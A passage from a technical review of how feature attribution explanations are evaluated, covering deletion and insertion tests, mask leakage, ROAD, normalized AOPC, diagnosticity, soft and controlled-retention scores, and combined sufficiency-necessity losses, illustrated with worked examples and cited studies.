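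The other cause is negative relevance. Gradient times input and SHAP can mark a pixel as evidence against the predicted class, and LeRF removes the most negative pixels first. Removing them should raise the score, but the network's confidence was already at least 99% on 59% of the images, so it could barely increase. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80% or lower, the methods with negative values did better than random on LeRF, although they did worse than random over the whole set.

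They also checked whether a metric ranked the methods in the same order for every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between judges, which is 1 if the rankings are identical across images and 0 if they agree no more than chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for MoRF with the average colour, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector. The best method on average was therefore a poor guide to the best method for a particular image.

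For SHAP, the MoRF and LeRF falls in score had a correlation of 0.77 across images, and for the other methods the correlation was between 0.11 and 0.53. A large fall is good on MoRF and bad on LeRF, so a positive correlation means that a method tended to do badly on one test for the images where it did well on the other. This could happen simply because some images lose their score whichever pixels are removed, so it doesn't show that the tests rank two explanations of the same image in opposite orders.

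Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, extended the comparison to eight image datasets and 14 attribution methods, with 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. To limit out-of-distribution effects, they removed at most 15% of the pixels in the deletion tests. They ran deletion and insertion in both orders, which separates two things that most studies change together. If insertion has the same 15% limit, the four versions compare as follows:

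| Version | Family | Original pixels present |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | Necessity | 85–100% |
| Deletion, least relevant first | Sufficiency | 85–100% |
| Insertion, most relevant first | Sufficiency | 0–15% |
| Insertion, least relevant first | Necessity | 0–15% |

The two deletion versions test different questions but do about the same amount of damage to the input, while ordinary deletion and ordinary insertion differ in both.

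Most of the metrics had low correlations with one another, which Gevaert and colleagues take as a sign that they measure different properties. The exceptions included strong negative correlations between the two orders of the same metric. They call these pairs largely redundant and suggest running only one order to save time. But if the scores are raw areas, a negative correlation would mean that the two orders agree, since a low area is good in one and a high area is good in the other. If high scores are good in both orders, it would mean that they disagree. Either way, one score helps predict the other, but that doesn't make them interchangeable for ranking explanations, especially as these correlations were also computed across images.

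In the same study's ImageNet experiments, scores from filling with a constant colour and scores from filling with random noise had correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 for the two deletion versions, but only 0.54 and 0.56 for the two insertion versions. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that different fillings mostly give redundant information. This conclusion fits deletion better than insertion, where filling covers nearly the whole image. Picard and colleagues found insertion more stable than deletion, but they compared average rankings of methods, which can stay stable while the scores of individual images change a great deal.

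Duan, Li and colleagues tested the widest range of models in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, which introduces a benchmark called Meta-Rank. They ranked eight attribution methods in 26 test cases, each a combination of a dataset, a network and a removal order. For nine pairs of dataset and network, they compared the MoRF ranking with the LeRF ranking. None of the nine rank correlations exceeded 0.8, the level above which they call a correlation strong.

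The rankings also changed when the removal order stayed the same. Duan and colleagues found a strong correlation in only 2 of 18 comparisons when they changed only the network, and in 5 of 18 when they changed only the dataset. In their illustrative example, the rankings hardly changed between the later stages of training one network, which suggests that the differences elsewhere are not just noise. A low correlation between MoRF and LeRF is thus part of a wider instability, and we can't tell from the nine comparisons how much of it comes from the filling.

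### Information in the shape of the mask

One way to deal with unfamiliar images is to train a model on them. In *RemOve And Retrain* (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, the evaluator removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, then trains a new model on the altered training images. If the removed pixels were the important ones, the new model should be much less accurate than the original. Gevaert and colleagues object that this tests a different model, which can use evidence that the original ignored. For example, if two features are redundant and only one is removed, the new model can learn to rely on the other.

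Another fault is that the mask, meaning the pattern of removed pixels, can itself reveal the class, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right of an image, and a good explanation highlights the object. Removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole on the same side. The new model can classify the image from the hole's position, so its accuracy doesn't fall and the explanation gets a bad score.

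Rong and colleagues describe this with *mutual information*, written I, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If x′ is the image after filling, C the class and M the mask, then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left-hand side is what the filled image reveals about the class, which largely determines how accurate a retrained model can be. On the right-hand side:

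- I(C; x′ | M) is what the filled image reveals to someone who already knows the mask. This is the quantity that the test is meant to measure.
- I(C; M) is what the mask reveals by itself.
- I(C; M | x′) is what the mask would still add for someone who has seen the filled image.

If every removed pixel has the same grey value, anyone who sees the image can recover the mask. Knowing the mask then adds no information beyond the image, so the last term is zero and the information in the mask counts in full.

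On CIFAR-10, the leak was large. Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, as black-and-white patterns, and it identified the class with almost 80% accuracy for the attribution method whose masks revealed the most. The same kind of network reached about 85% on the full photographs. When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed value, a small additional network could tell them from the original ones almost without error.

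A leak of this kind raises the retrained model's accuracy in both removal orders, which worsens an explanation's MoRF score and improves its LeRF score. The results for Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad fit this pattern. After retraining with fixed-value filling, accuracy barely changed, from 74.9% with the top 10% of pixels removed to 75.0% with the top half removed. Among the four variants of Integrated Gradients, this one ranked last on MoRF and first on LeRF.

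To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The pixels directly above, below and beside it each have a weight of 1/6, and the diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages. They call this method *noisy linear imputation* and the test that uses it without retraining *ROAD* (RemOve And Debias).

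One study compared eight attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and three averaged variants of each. For every share of removed pixels, it ranked the methods on removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) and on removing the least relevant first (LeRF), then computed the correlation between the two rankings. On CIFAR-10, filling the removed pixels with a fixed value gave a correlation of −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. Noisy linear imputation raised it to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without, and Integrated Gradients and its three variants ranked in the same order on both tests.

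ROAD is also much faster because it skips retraining, so evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour. Rong and colleagues argue that evaluators can skip this step because, with the new filling, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 for MoRF and 0.94 for LeRF.

Rong and colleagues report less favourable results in the appendices of the same paper, where they add a dataset of food photographs (Food-101) and a generative network that fills in the removed features.

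| Images | Filling | MoRF–LeRF correlation with retraining | MoRF–LeRF correlation without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fixed value | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noisy linear | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generative network | 0.32 | −0.07 |
| Food-101 | Fixed value | −0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101 | Noisy linear | 0.26 | −0.03 |
| Food-101 | Generative network | 0.32 | −0.44 |

Without retraining, as in ROAD, the better fillings made the two orders agree less on Food-101. Rong and colleagues call the decrease slight and note that the methods' curves are very close on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking. That is a reasonable warning about noise, but the improvement seen on CIFAR-10 still did not appear on the larger images.

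The generative network's results are harder to explain by leakage. On CIFAR-10, the network hid the mask better than noisy linear imputation did. If leakage caused most of the disagreement, the network should have produced the most agreement, but it produced much less. It may have introduced errors, since it added new markings to a dog in one image and left visible artefacts when most of an image was missing.

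Leakage also can't fully explain the results for a model that hasn't been retrained, because that model has had no chance to learn what the removed regions indicate. Noisy linear imputation makes the mask harder to see and the image look more natural. The rise from 0.01 to 0.58 without retraining may be due more to the natural look than to the hidden mask, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

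Duan and colleagues tried ROAD's filling on two further combinations of dataset and network and again found no strong correlation between any of the rankings. But their scale classes a correlation of 0.61 as moderate and 0.58 as weak, so even ROAD's best results would not have counted as strong. Their finding therefore contradicts Rong and colleagues less directly than it appears to.

Rong and colleagues warn that perfect agreement between the MoRF and LeRF rankings might not be desirable. An attribution method could be especially good at identifying irrelevant pixels, and it should then rank higher on LeRF than on MoRF. A filling that forced the two rankings to match would hide that strength.

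### Better scores for the same explanations

If the scores depend on how a model responds to inputs with features removed, someone can improve them by changing only that response. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) greatly raised a text model's two ERASER scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs.

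The film review illustrates such a change. With only the plot phrase highlighted, SUFF was 0.03 and COMP was 0.04. Suppose we add a component to the model that detects altered texts. If the input is an isolated phrase, the model now returns 0.98, its score for the full review. If the input is the review with a phrase cut out, the model returns 0.02. The component doesn't change the score for a complete review.

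SUFF improves from 0.03 to 0, and COMP improves from 0.04 to 0.96. The model behaves exactly as before on every complete review, and it still relies on both the remark about the acting and the one about the plot. The explanation also stays the same if the attribution method uses only complete reviews, as a gradient does. LIME runs the model on altered texts, so its explanations could change.

The trick works because complete reviews, isolated phrases and reviews with gaps look different, so a model can treat them differently. Two models trained without any intent to manipulate the scores may also respond differently to fragments, so the one with the better ERASER scores need not have the more faithful explanations. Comparing two explanations of the same model reduces this problem, because both are scored on the same model's responses to incomplete text, but the four-token example shows that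 the problem can still occur.

### How much of the disagreement comes from removal

The best evidence that the removal method causes disagreement between the MoRF and LeRF rankings is Rong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison. It changed how removed pixels were filled in but kept the same photographs and attribution methods and, in the version without retraining, the same classifier. The correlation between the two rankings rose by about 0.6. The rankings of those eight methods had barely agreed under fixed-value filling, mostly because of the filling itself.

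We can't turn this into a percentage that applies elsewhere, because on Food-101 the same change reduced agreement in the version without retraining. Where correlations remain below 1, the gap reflects both the model's real interactions and other factors, including noise, the remaining damage to the images and differences such as the treatment of negative relevance. Unless a model is additive, J also depends on the baseline, so changing the filling can alter the interaction being measured as well as the error in measuring it.

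None of these studies counts how often two explanations of the same prediction swap ranks. Tomsett and colleagues and Gevaert and colleagues correlate scores across images, while Rong and colleagues and Duan and colleagues compare rankings of methods over whole datasets. Counting reversals would require scoring each image on both tests with the same baseline, then repeating this with other baselines. If a reversal disappears when both tests share a baseline, the difference in baselines caused it. A reversal that persists under several quite different baselines is better evidence about the model, but not proof, because testing a short rationale for sufficiency leaves a nearly empty image whichever baseline is used.

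## How explanation length and the model itself change both scores

Even with a suitable baseline, an explanation's SUFF and COMP scores depend on its length and on the model, as well as on whether it names the right features. Longer rationales tend to score better, and a perfectly accurate explanation can score better on one model than on another.

### Why longer rationales score better

If every feature raises the model score, adding a feature to the rationale raises s(R), which improves SUFF, and lowers s(x∖R), which improves COMP. The whole input therefore gets the best possible result on both tests, a SUFF of 0 and a COMP of T (the total rise from the empty input to the full one), even though highlighting everything explains nothing. In the four-token example, where the tokens contribute 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05, the three weakest tokens together score 0.4 on both tests, the same as the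 strongest token alone.

Which explanation scores better can depend on the rationale length we pick, even if we compare only rationales of equal length. Suppose explanation A ranks the four tokens 1, 4, 2, 3 and explanation B ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4.

| Tokens highlighted | SUFF of A | SUFF of B | COMP of A | COMP of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
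| 3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

A ranks the strongest token first, so it does better on both scores when the rationale has one token. It ranks the weakest token second, so B does better on both at two and three tokens. Because the model is additive, SUFF and COMP favor the same attribution at every length, and only the length changes which one they favor.

DeYoung and colleagues average over several lengths, but the evaluator still has to choose which lengths to include. A has the higher average COMP over one and two tokens (0.425 against 0.4), while B has the higher average over one, two and three (0.517 against 0.5). Another option is to subtract a penalty from COMP for each token. With a penalty of 0.1, the best rationale is the top three tokens, and with 0.18, it is the top two. The evaluator then has to justify the size of the penalty instead of the length.

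Another approach is to check whether a rationale contains padding. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) dropped a random share of the rationale's tokens, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%, and plotted how fast each score got worse. A dropped token is treated as part of the remaining text, so the model no longer sees it in the sufficiency test but does see it in the necessity test.

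| What the rationale mostly contains | Sufficiency worsens | Comprehensiveness worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that each carry separate evidence | Fast | Fast |
| Redundant tokens | Slowly | Fast |
| Irrelevant tokens | Slowly | Slowly |
| Tokens that need each other | Fast | Slowly |

When a rationale keeps only one of two redundant tokens, that token is enough for the prediction, but the dropped one keeps the model's score up when the evaluator removes the rationale. If the two tokens depend on each other, the one kept is not enough, but removing it lowers the model's score. In six datasets with rationales marked by people, Carton and colleagues found mostly redundancy in the three tasks that classify a single text, such as film reviews, and dependence in two of the three tasks that compare a text with a question or claim. In the third, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, sufficiency and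 necessity both worsened quickly as tokens were dropped. They interpreted this as irrelevance, but in their own scheme it indicates a concise rationale.

### How far the score can fall

SUFF and COMP also depend on T. If a model gives its predicted class a high score for an empty input, T is small, and almost any rationale looks sufficient and unnecessary. Carton and colleagues give the example of a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and predicts "no attack" for a blank comment. For one harmless comment, an empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, where 1 is best, and a comprehensiveness of 0.

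They therefore divided by T, which they call the *null difference*. In the notation used here, and leaving out the step that keeps each value between 0 and 1, their scores are

normalized sufficiency = 1 − SUFF(R)/T

normalized comprehensiveness = COMP(R)/T

High values are now good for both scores. Since SUFF(R) + COMP(R) = T + J(R), normalized comprehensiveness minus normalized sufficiency is J(R)/T. The two scores are equal when the model is additive, and the gap measures the interaction between the rationale and the rest of the input. For the film review with only the plot phrase highlighted, T is 0.48, so normalized sufficiency is 0.94 and normalized comprehensiveness is 0.08. The gap of −0.85 comes from the redundant remark about the acting.

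Dividing by T removed some apparent differences between explanations. In FEVER, comprehensiveness no longer differed between claims that the text supported and claims that it refuted. A similar difference between positive and negative film reviews remained after normalization, so the model's bias towards one class couldn't explain it.

The same human rationales also scored differently on different models. Before normalization, they were less sufficient for RoBERTa, a language model, than for logistic regression or random forests on five of the six datasets, even though RoBERTa was the most accurate model. Both normalized scores kept fluctuating during RoBERTa's training after its accuracy had levelled off.

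### Normalized AOPC

Two models with the same T can still differ in the best score any explanation can reach. Edin and colleagues, in the ACL 2025 version of their paper, trace this to how many features a model uses and how it combines them.

As averages over all N removal steps, SUFF and COMP are the same quantity, AOPC, for opposite removal orders. Each model and input has a lowest attainable AOPC, L (the best SUFF and the worst COMP), and a highest, U (the reverse). Edin and colleagues compare these limits in four small models, including the OR and AND models from earlier. Each has four features and outputs 1 when all are present:

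| Model | L | U |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, contributions 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Additive, contributions 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| OR: 0.7 for feature 1 or 2, 0.3 for feature 3 or 4 | 0.325 | 0.6 |
| AND: 0.7 for features 1 and 2, 0.3 for features 3 and 4 | 0.65 | 0.925 |

When COMP removes the features of the 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 model in the order given by a correct ranking, the model's output falls by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1, an average of 0.75. A correct ranking for the other additive model gets 0.9 and also has a better SUFF. Edin and colleagues conclude that both scores get worse when a model relies on more features. How evenly the features contribute also matters. If all four contributed 0.25, every ranking would get 0.625 on both scores, so neither would distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

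Interactions between features shift the whole range of possible scores. Redundancy in the OR model makes a good SUFF easy to reach and a high COMP impossible, and the AND model does the reverse. Even the worst ranking for the AND model has a COMP of 0.65, higher than the 0.6 of the best ranking for the OR model. Carton and colleagues' correction wouldn't remove this difference, because T is 1 for all four models.

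Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the limits for that model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − L) / (U − L)

After normalization, a perfect COMP becomes 1 and a perfect SUFF becomes 0. (The paper's printed formula subtracts U in the numerator, which would give values from −1 to 0, but the accompanying algorithm subtracts L.) Correct rankings for the two additive models get identical scores. However, normalization does not make one ranking best on both tests. In the OR model, any ranking with a COMP of 0.6 has a SUFF of 0.4, so its normalized scores are 1 for COMP and 0.27 for SUFF.

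For a single input, L and U are constants, so rescaling can't change which of two explanations scores better. If SUFF and COMP rank the two explanations in opposite orders, they still do after rescaling. Rescaling can change averages over many inputs, because dividing by U − L gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range.

The exact version of NAOPC finds L and U by trying all N! orders, about 479 million for 12 features. Many orders share the same altered inputs, so storing the results would cut the model runs to 2¹² = 4,096, but even 2ᴺ runs are impractical for a paragraph of text. The approximate version uses *beam search*, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the B best partial orders at each length. It searches once for each limit and takes on the order of B × N² model runs. Edin and colleagues choose B by starting at 1 and doubling it until the limits settle.

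They tested twelve language models, based on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, with eight attribution methods. The texts came from three sentiment datasets (Yelp, IMDB and SST2), a news classification dataset (AG-News) and SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. On Yelp reviews of up to 12 words, U was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a COMP of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

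On longer texts, Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after normalization with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same:

| Dataset | Ranking of models, COMP | Ranking of models, SUFF | Ranking of methods, COMP | Ranking of methods, SUFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
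| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization changed the ranking of models more than the ranking of attribution methods within a model, except for SUFF on SNLI. The SNLI and AG-News figures are based on only three models each, so a single swap in the ranking changes them a lot. The paper lists eleven earlier studies that compared AOPC scores across models and may have drawn wrong conclusions. It recommends normalizing unless the aim is only to rank attribution methods on one model, though it tested too few models and tasks to rule out that normalization is needed there too.

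With B = 5, the beam search gave almost the same rankings as the exact version on short texts. This was also enough for most of the longer texts, but AG-News needed B = 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that some features there matter only when several are removed together, though they haven't tested this. With B = 5, the search took about a minute on BERT for a text of 100 features and ten minutes for one of 512.

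Some differences between models remained after normalization. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method had a normalized COMP of 0.75 for BERT and 0.44 for RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may fit the methods' assumptions less well, such as the assumption that features act independently.

### Telling real attributions from random ones

If so much besides the explanation affects SUFF and COMP, we need some evidence that they detect faithfulness at all. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a test called *diagnosticity*. For a metric F and two explanations u and v of the same prediction, it is

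D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of an explanation, so they took one explanation, u, from a real attribution method, made another, v, by giving each word a random score, and assumed that u was very likely to be more faithful than v. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three text datasets and two types of network.

The real attribution got the better COMP score in 76.7% of pairs for BERT and 75.5% for a convolutional network, and the better SUFF score in 73.6% and 75.1%. These were the two best results among six metrics for each network. Each score also takes only about five extra model runs, so Chan and colleagues recommend always using both.

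The metrics still gave conflicting rankings of real attributions. For the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", SUFF ranked word omission, a form of leave-one-out, first of four methods and LIME last. LIME ranked first and word omission last on a necessity test that counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the prediction flips.

Two metrics can both pass the diagnosticity test yet measure different things. As an example, we add 17 columns to the temperature model from earlier, s = 0.8 max(z₁, z₂) + 0.2 z₃, which ignores them. One rationale contains both temperature readings, {1, 2}, and another contains one reading and humidity, {1, 3}. We compare each rationale with every possible pair of the 20 columns, treating each pair as a random draw.

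| Rationale | Pairs it beats on SUFF | Pairs it beats on COMP |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 80.5% | 99.5% |
| {1, 3} | 98.9% | 89.5% |

If the real explanations are an even mixture of these two, SUFF has a diagnosticity of 89.7% and COMP one of 94.5%, well above what Chan and colleagues measured. Both are high because most random pairs contain nothing the model uses, so almost any relevant rationale beats them on both scores. In a direct comparison, however, SUFF still ranks {1, 3} higher and COMP ranks {1, 2} higher.

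Chan and colleagues' diagnosticities of 73.6% for SUFF and 76.7% for COMP don't show that the two scores agree about random attributions. The scores could still rank almost half of the pairs in opposite order.

### Hiding part of each token

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to avoid choosing a rationale length. A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and they randomly set some of these numbers to zero instead of keeping or deleting whole tokens. If an attribution gives a token an importance *a* between 0 and 1, *soft sufficiency* keeps each number in the token's vector with probability *a*, and *soft comprehensiveness* keeps it with probability 1 − *a*. They then applied Carton and colleagues' normalization and called the normalized scores Soft-NS and Soft-NC.

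Soft scores use the attribution values of all the tokens, not just the order of the top few. Zhao and Aletras also argue that inputs with partly hidden tokens stay closer to the model's training data than inputs with missing tokens.

They measured diagnosticity on four text datasets with five attribution methods:

| Test | Ordinary version | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
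| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better, but only soft comprehensiveness scored above 0.5, the level expected by chance, and so favoured real attributions more often than not. The ordinary scores are far below Chan and colleagues' figures of about 0.75. One possible reason is that Chan and colleagues included LIME and word omission, which remove words and observe the score much as the metrics do. Zhao and Aletras used only methods based on attention, gradients or activations. Another possible reason is that Zhao and Aletras count every negative SUFF or COMP as zero, which creates ties, and ties count as failures.

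The two soft scores also gave different results when real attributions were compared with random ones. On AG-News, the real attribution scored better in 65% of cases under soft comprehensiveness but in only 29% under soft sufficiency.

Zhao and Aletras also measured how rationale length affects the ordinary scores. Both scores rose as rationales got longer, but their diagnosticity, meaning how well they separate real attributions from random ones, often fell, because a long random rationale contains plenty of real evidence. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, rationales covering 30% of the text scored better than those covering 20%, but diagnosticity was lower. Choosing the length with the best scores can therefore make the scores less trustworthy.

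### Controlling how much of the input remains

*ReAGent* (2024) adapted the soft scores to models that generate text. These models produce a probability for every possible next token, so the adapted scores use the *Hellinger distance* to measure how much the whole distribution changes when the input changes.

Soft scores have a length problem of their own, because an attribution with larger values keeps more of the input in the sufficiency test and removes more of it in the comprehensiveness test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct for this. They raise every importance value to a power α, chosen so that the average value equals a target π:

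(1/m) × Σ aᵢ^α = π, for i = 1 to m

Here m is the number of tokens. Every attribution then keeps the same expected share of the input in the sufficiency test and removes the same share in the comprehensiveness test. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. They call the corrected scores π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

The four-token model shows both the bias and the correction. If the score rises in proportion to how much of each token remains, soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness are equal.

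| Importance values | Tokens kept on average | Soft score | Soft score at π = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Before the correction, the attribution that scores all tokens equally ranks best, even though it doesn't distinguish the tokens that matter. With π fixed at 0.4, it ranks last. The correction is incomplete, though. The attribution in the second row is double the one in the first row, and it still scores higher because raising the smaller values to a power flattens the differences between them.

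Huang and Chan found the same bias in real data. On IMDb film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random importance values kept 80 words on average, while DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input, kept 20. Value Zeroing, which blanks one token's representation at a time, kept 8. On uncorrected soft sufficiency, the random values beat six of the seven real methods, and Value Zeroing came last. After the correction, the random values came last and Value Zeroing was in the top two on both Llama and a second model, Mistral-7B.

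Sufficiency and comprehensiveness still ranked methods differently when the amounts were equal. Averaged over five datasets, Huang and Chan's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, ranked first of nine on corrected soft comprehensiveness for both models, but seventh of nine on corrected soft sufficiency. They attribute the difference to how the methods spread their values, since Grad-ELLM covers a lot of relevant text while sparser methods pick out the most important words more precisely.

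Grad-ELLM's first places are less certain than the split. Huang and Chan chose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model by picking the setting that scored best on these same metrics, while most of the competing methods ran with default settings. On Llama, the average is also dominated by BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores reach 2.4 while those on the other datasets stay below 1. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM ranks fourth on Llama, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT.

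Corrected soft comprehensiveness was also poor at distinguishing random values from real attributions. On average, random values beat three of the eight real methods on Llama and two on Mistral, but they beat none on corrected soft sufficiency. The real methods' advantage over random values appeared mainly when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan can't say whether the models need that much context to do the task or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

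Huang and Chan also ran the test with the model's attention frozen at its pattern for the intact text, so that the model couldn't redirect attention to the remaining words. On Llama, this moved Grad-ELLM from first to seventh on corrected soft comprehensiveness and put Value Zeroing first. Both tests removed the same amount of text, so the change in ranking came from how the model processed what was left.

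## Whether to combine the two scores or report them separately

Researchers sometimes need a single number, for example to train an attribution method or to choose the best rationale for an input. Combining the sufficiency and necessity scores gives them one, and a good combined score rules out rationales that pass only one test. But a rationale that is stronger on sufficiency can get the same combined score as one that is stronger on necessity.

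### Searching for features that pass both tests

In *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, Bharti, Yi and Sulam measure how far a rationale falls short on each test and add up the two shortfalls. With the absolute difference as the measure of distance, the shortfalls are

Δsuf(R) = |s(x) − s(R)|

Δnec(R) = |s(Rᶜ) − s(∅)|

A rationale passes a test if its shortfall is at most the tolerance, ε. The combined loss is

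Δuni(R) = α Δsuf(R) + (1 − α) Δnec(R)

The weight α ranges from 0, where only necessity counts, to 1, where only sufficiency counts. The aim is to find the set with the smallest loss among those with at most τ features.

Δnec usually ranks rationales in the same order as COMP, because Δnec(R) = T − COMP(R) whenever s(Rᶜ) is at least s(∅). The two measures diverge when removing a rationale pushes the score below the baseline s(∅). In the review "not good", deleting "not" leaves "good", which scores 0.1 for "negative", while a blank text scores 0.5. COMP is an excellent 0.8, but Δnec is 0.4, as large as T.

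The lender with two routes to approval, a salary and low debts (features 1 and 2) or a guarantor and collateral (3 and 4), shows what the combined loss achieves:

| Rationale | Δsuf | Δnec | Δuni at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| {1, 3} | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The set {1, 2, 3} contains a complete route, so it is enough for approval. Removing it leaves only the collateral, so the lender refuses. A search that allows three features finds this set or another set of three, since they all pass both tests. A search based on either test alone could stop at a pair.

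Bharti, Yi and Sulam prove three results about such searches. Their Lemma 4.1 states that if the combined loss of a rationale is ε, then

Δsuf ≤ ε/α and Δnec ≤ ε/(1 − α)

This follows because neither shortfall can be negative, so neither weighted term can exceed the total loss. With α = 0.5, a loss of 0.05 means that each shortfall is at most 0.1. A loss of 0.5 means only that each is at most 1, which is true of every rationale in the lender example.

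A set is *super sufficient* if it stays sufficient whatever features we add to it, and *super necessary* if it stays necessary whatever features we add. Suppose ε is less than half the distance between s(x) and s(∅). Then, by Lemma 4.2, a sufficient set and a necessary set share at least one feature if the sufficient set is super sufficient or the necessary set is super necessary.

To see why, suppose that a super sufficient set A and a necessary set B share no features. All of A then lies outside B, so the features outside B are sufficient and their score is within ε of s(x). But B is necessary, so the same score is within ε of s(∅). So s(x) and s(∅) are within 2ε of each other, which contradicts the assumption about ε. The argument is a graded version of the hitting-set argument for logic-based explanations.

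Theorem 4.1 takes a super sufficient set of size τ₁ and a super necessary set of size τ₂, and concludes that some set R* satisfies

Δuni(R*) ≤ ε and max(τ₁, τ₂) ≤ |R*| < τ₁ + τ₂

The proof takes the union of the two sets. The union passes both tests because adding features preserves both properties, and it has fewer than τ₁ + τ₂ features because the two sets overlap. In the lender example, adding a feature never lowers the score, so {1, 2} is super sufficient and {1, 3} is super necessary. Their union is {1, 2, 3}, with a loss of 0 and a size of 3, which lies between 2 and 4 as the theorem requires.

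The union may not be the smallest set that passes both tests. If a lender approves anyone with at least two of three assets, {1, 2} is sufficient and {2, 3} is necessary, and their union contains all three assets. But {1, 2} passes both tests on its own, because the remaining asset isn't enough for approval. The theorem gives an upper limit on the size of the smallest rationale that passes both tests, and a search may find one smaller than the union.

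If the length limit is too tight for any set to pass both tests, which set has the lowest combined loss depends on α. In the temperature model, s = 0.8 max(z₁, z₂) + 0.2 z₃, the pair {1, 2} has a combined loss of 0.2 at every α. The pair {1, 3} has a loss of 0.8(1 − α), which is lower once α exceeds 0.75. An evaluator who reports a single winner has therefore chosen how much weight to give sufficiency relative to necessity, and nothing in the model determines that weight.

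### The link to Shapley values

At α = 0.5 the combined loss has a simple meaning, as long as s(R) and s(Rᶜ) both lie between s(∅) and s(x). In that case

Δuni(R) = ½ [T + SUFF(R) − COMP(R)]

Now treat the rationale and the rest of the input as two players in a game and compute the Shapley value of the rationale. It can join first, which raises the score by s(R) − s(∅), or last, which raises it by s(x) − s(Rᶜ). Averaging the two gives

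φ(R) = ½ [T − SUFF(R) + COMP(R)] = T − Δuni(R)

Lowering the combined loss by 0.1 therefore raises the rationale's Shapley value by 0.1. When scores can leave that range, Bharti, Yi and Sulam define the game's payoff as minus the distance from s(x), and prove an inequality instead:

φ(R) ≥ |s(x) − s(∅)| − Δuni(R)

The inequality is stated for any α, but the proof covers only α = 0.5, and the inequality can fail at other values. In the lender example, the Shapley value for {1, 2} is 0.5. At α = 0.9 the combined loss is 0.1, so the inequality would require a Shapley value of at least 0.9.

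The Shapley value of {1, 3} is also 0.5, so, like the combined loss at α = 0.5, it doesn't distinguish the two pairs.

### What the combined search found

The experiments on tabular data used ten features and 100 new inputs, with sets limited to three, six or nine features. Bharti, Yi and Sulam varied α and recorded how much the best set differed from the one selected by necessity alone. For a random forest, about 81% accurate, that predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000, the three-feature sets changed steadily as α rose. The six-feature sets changed quickly as soon as sufficiency had any weight, then more slowly.

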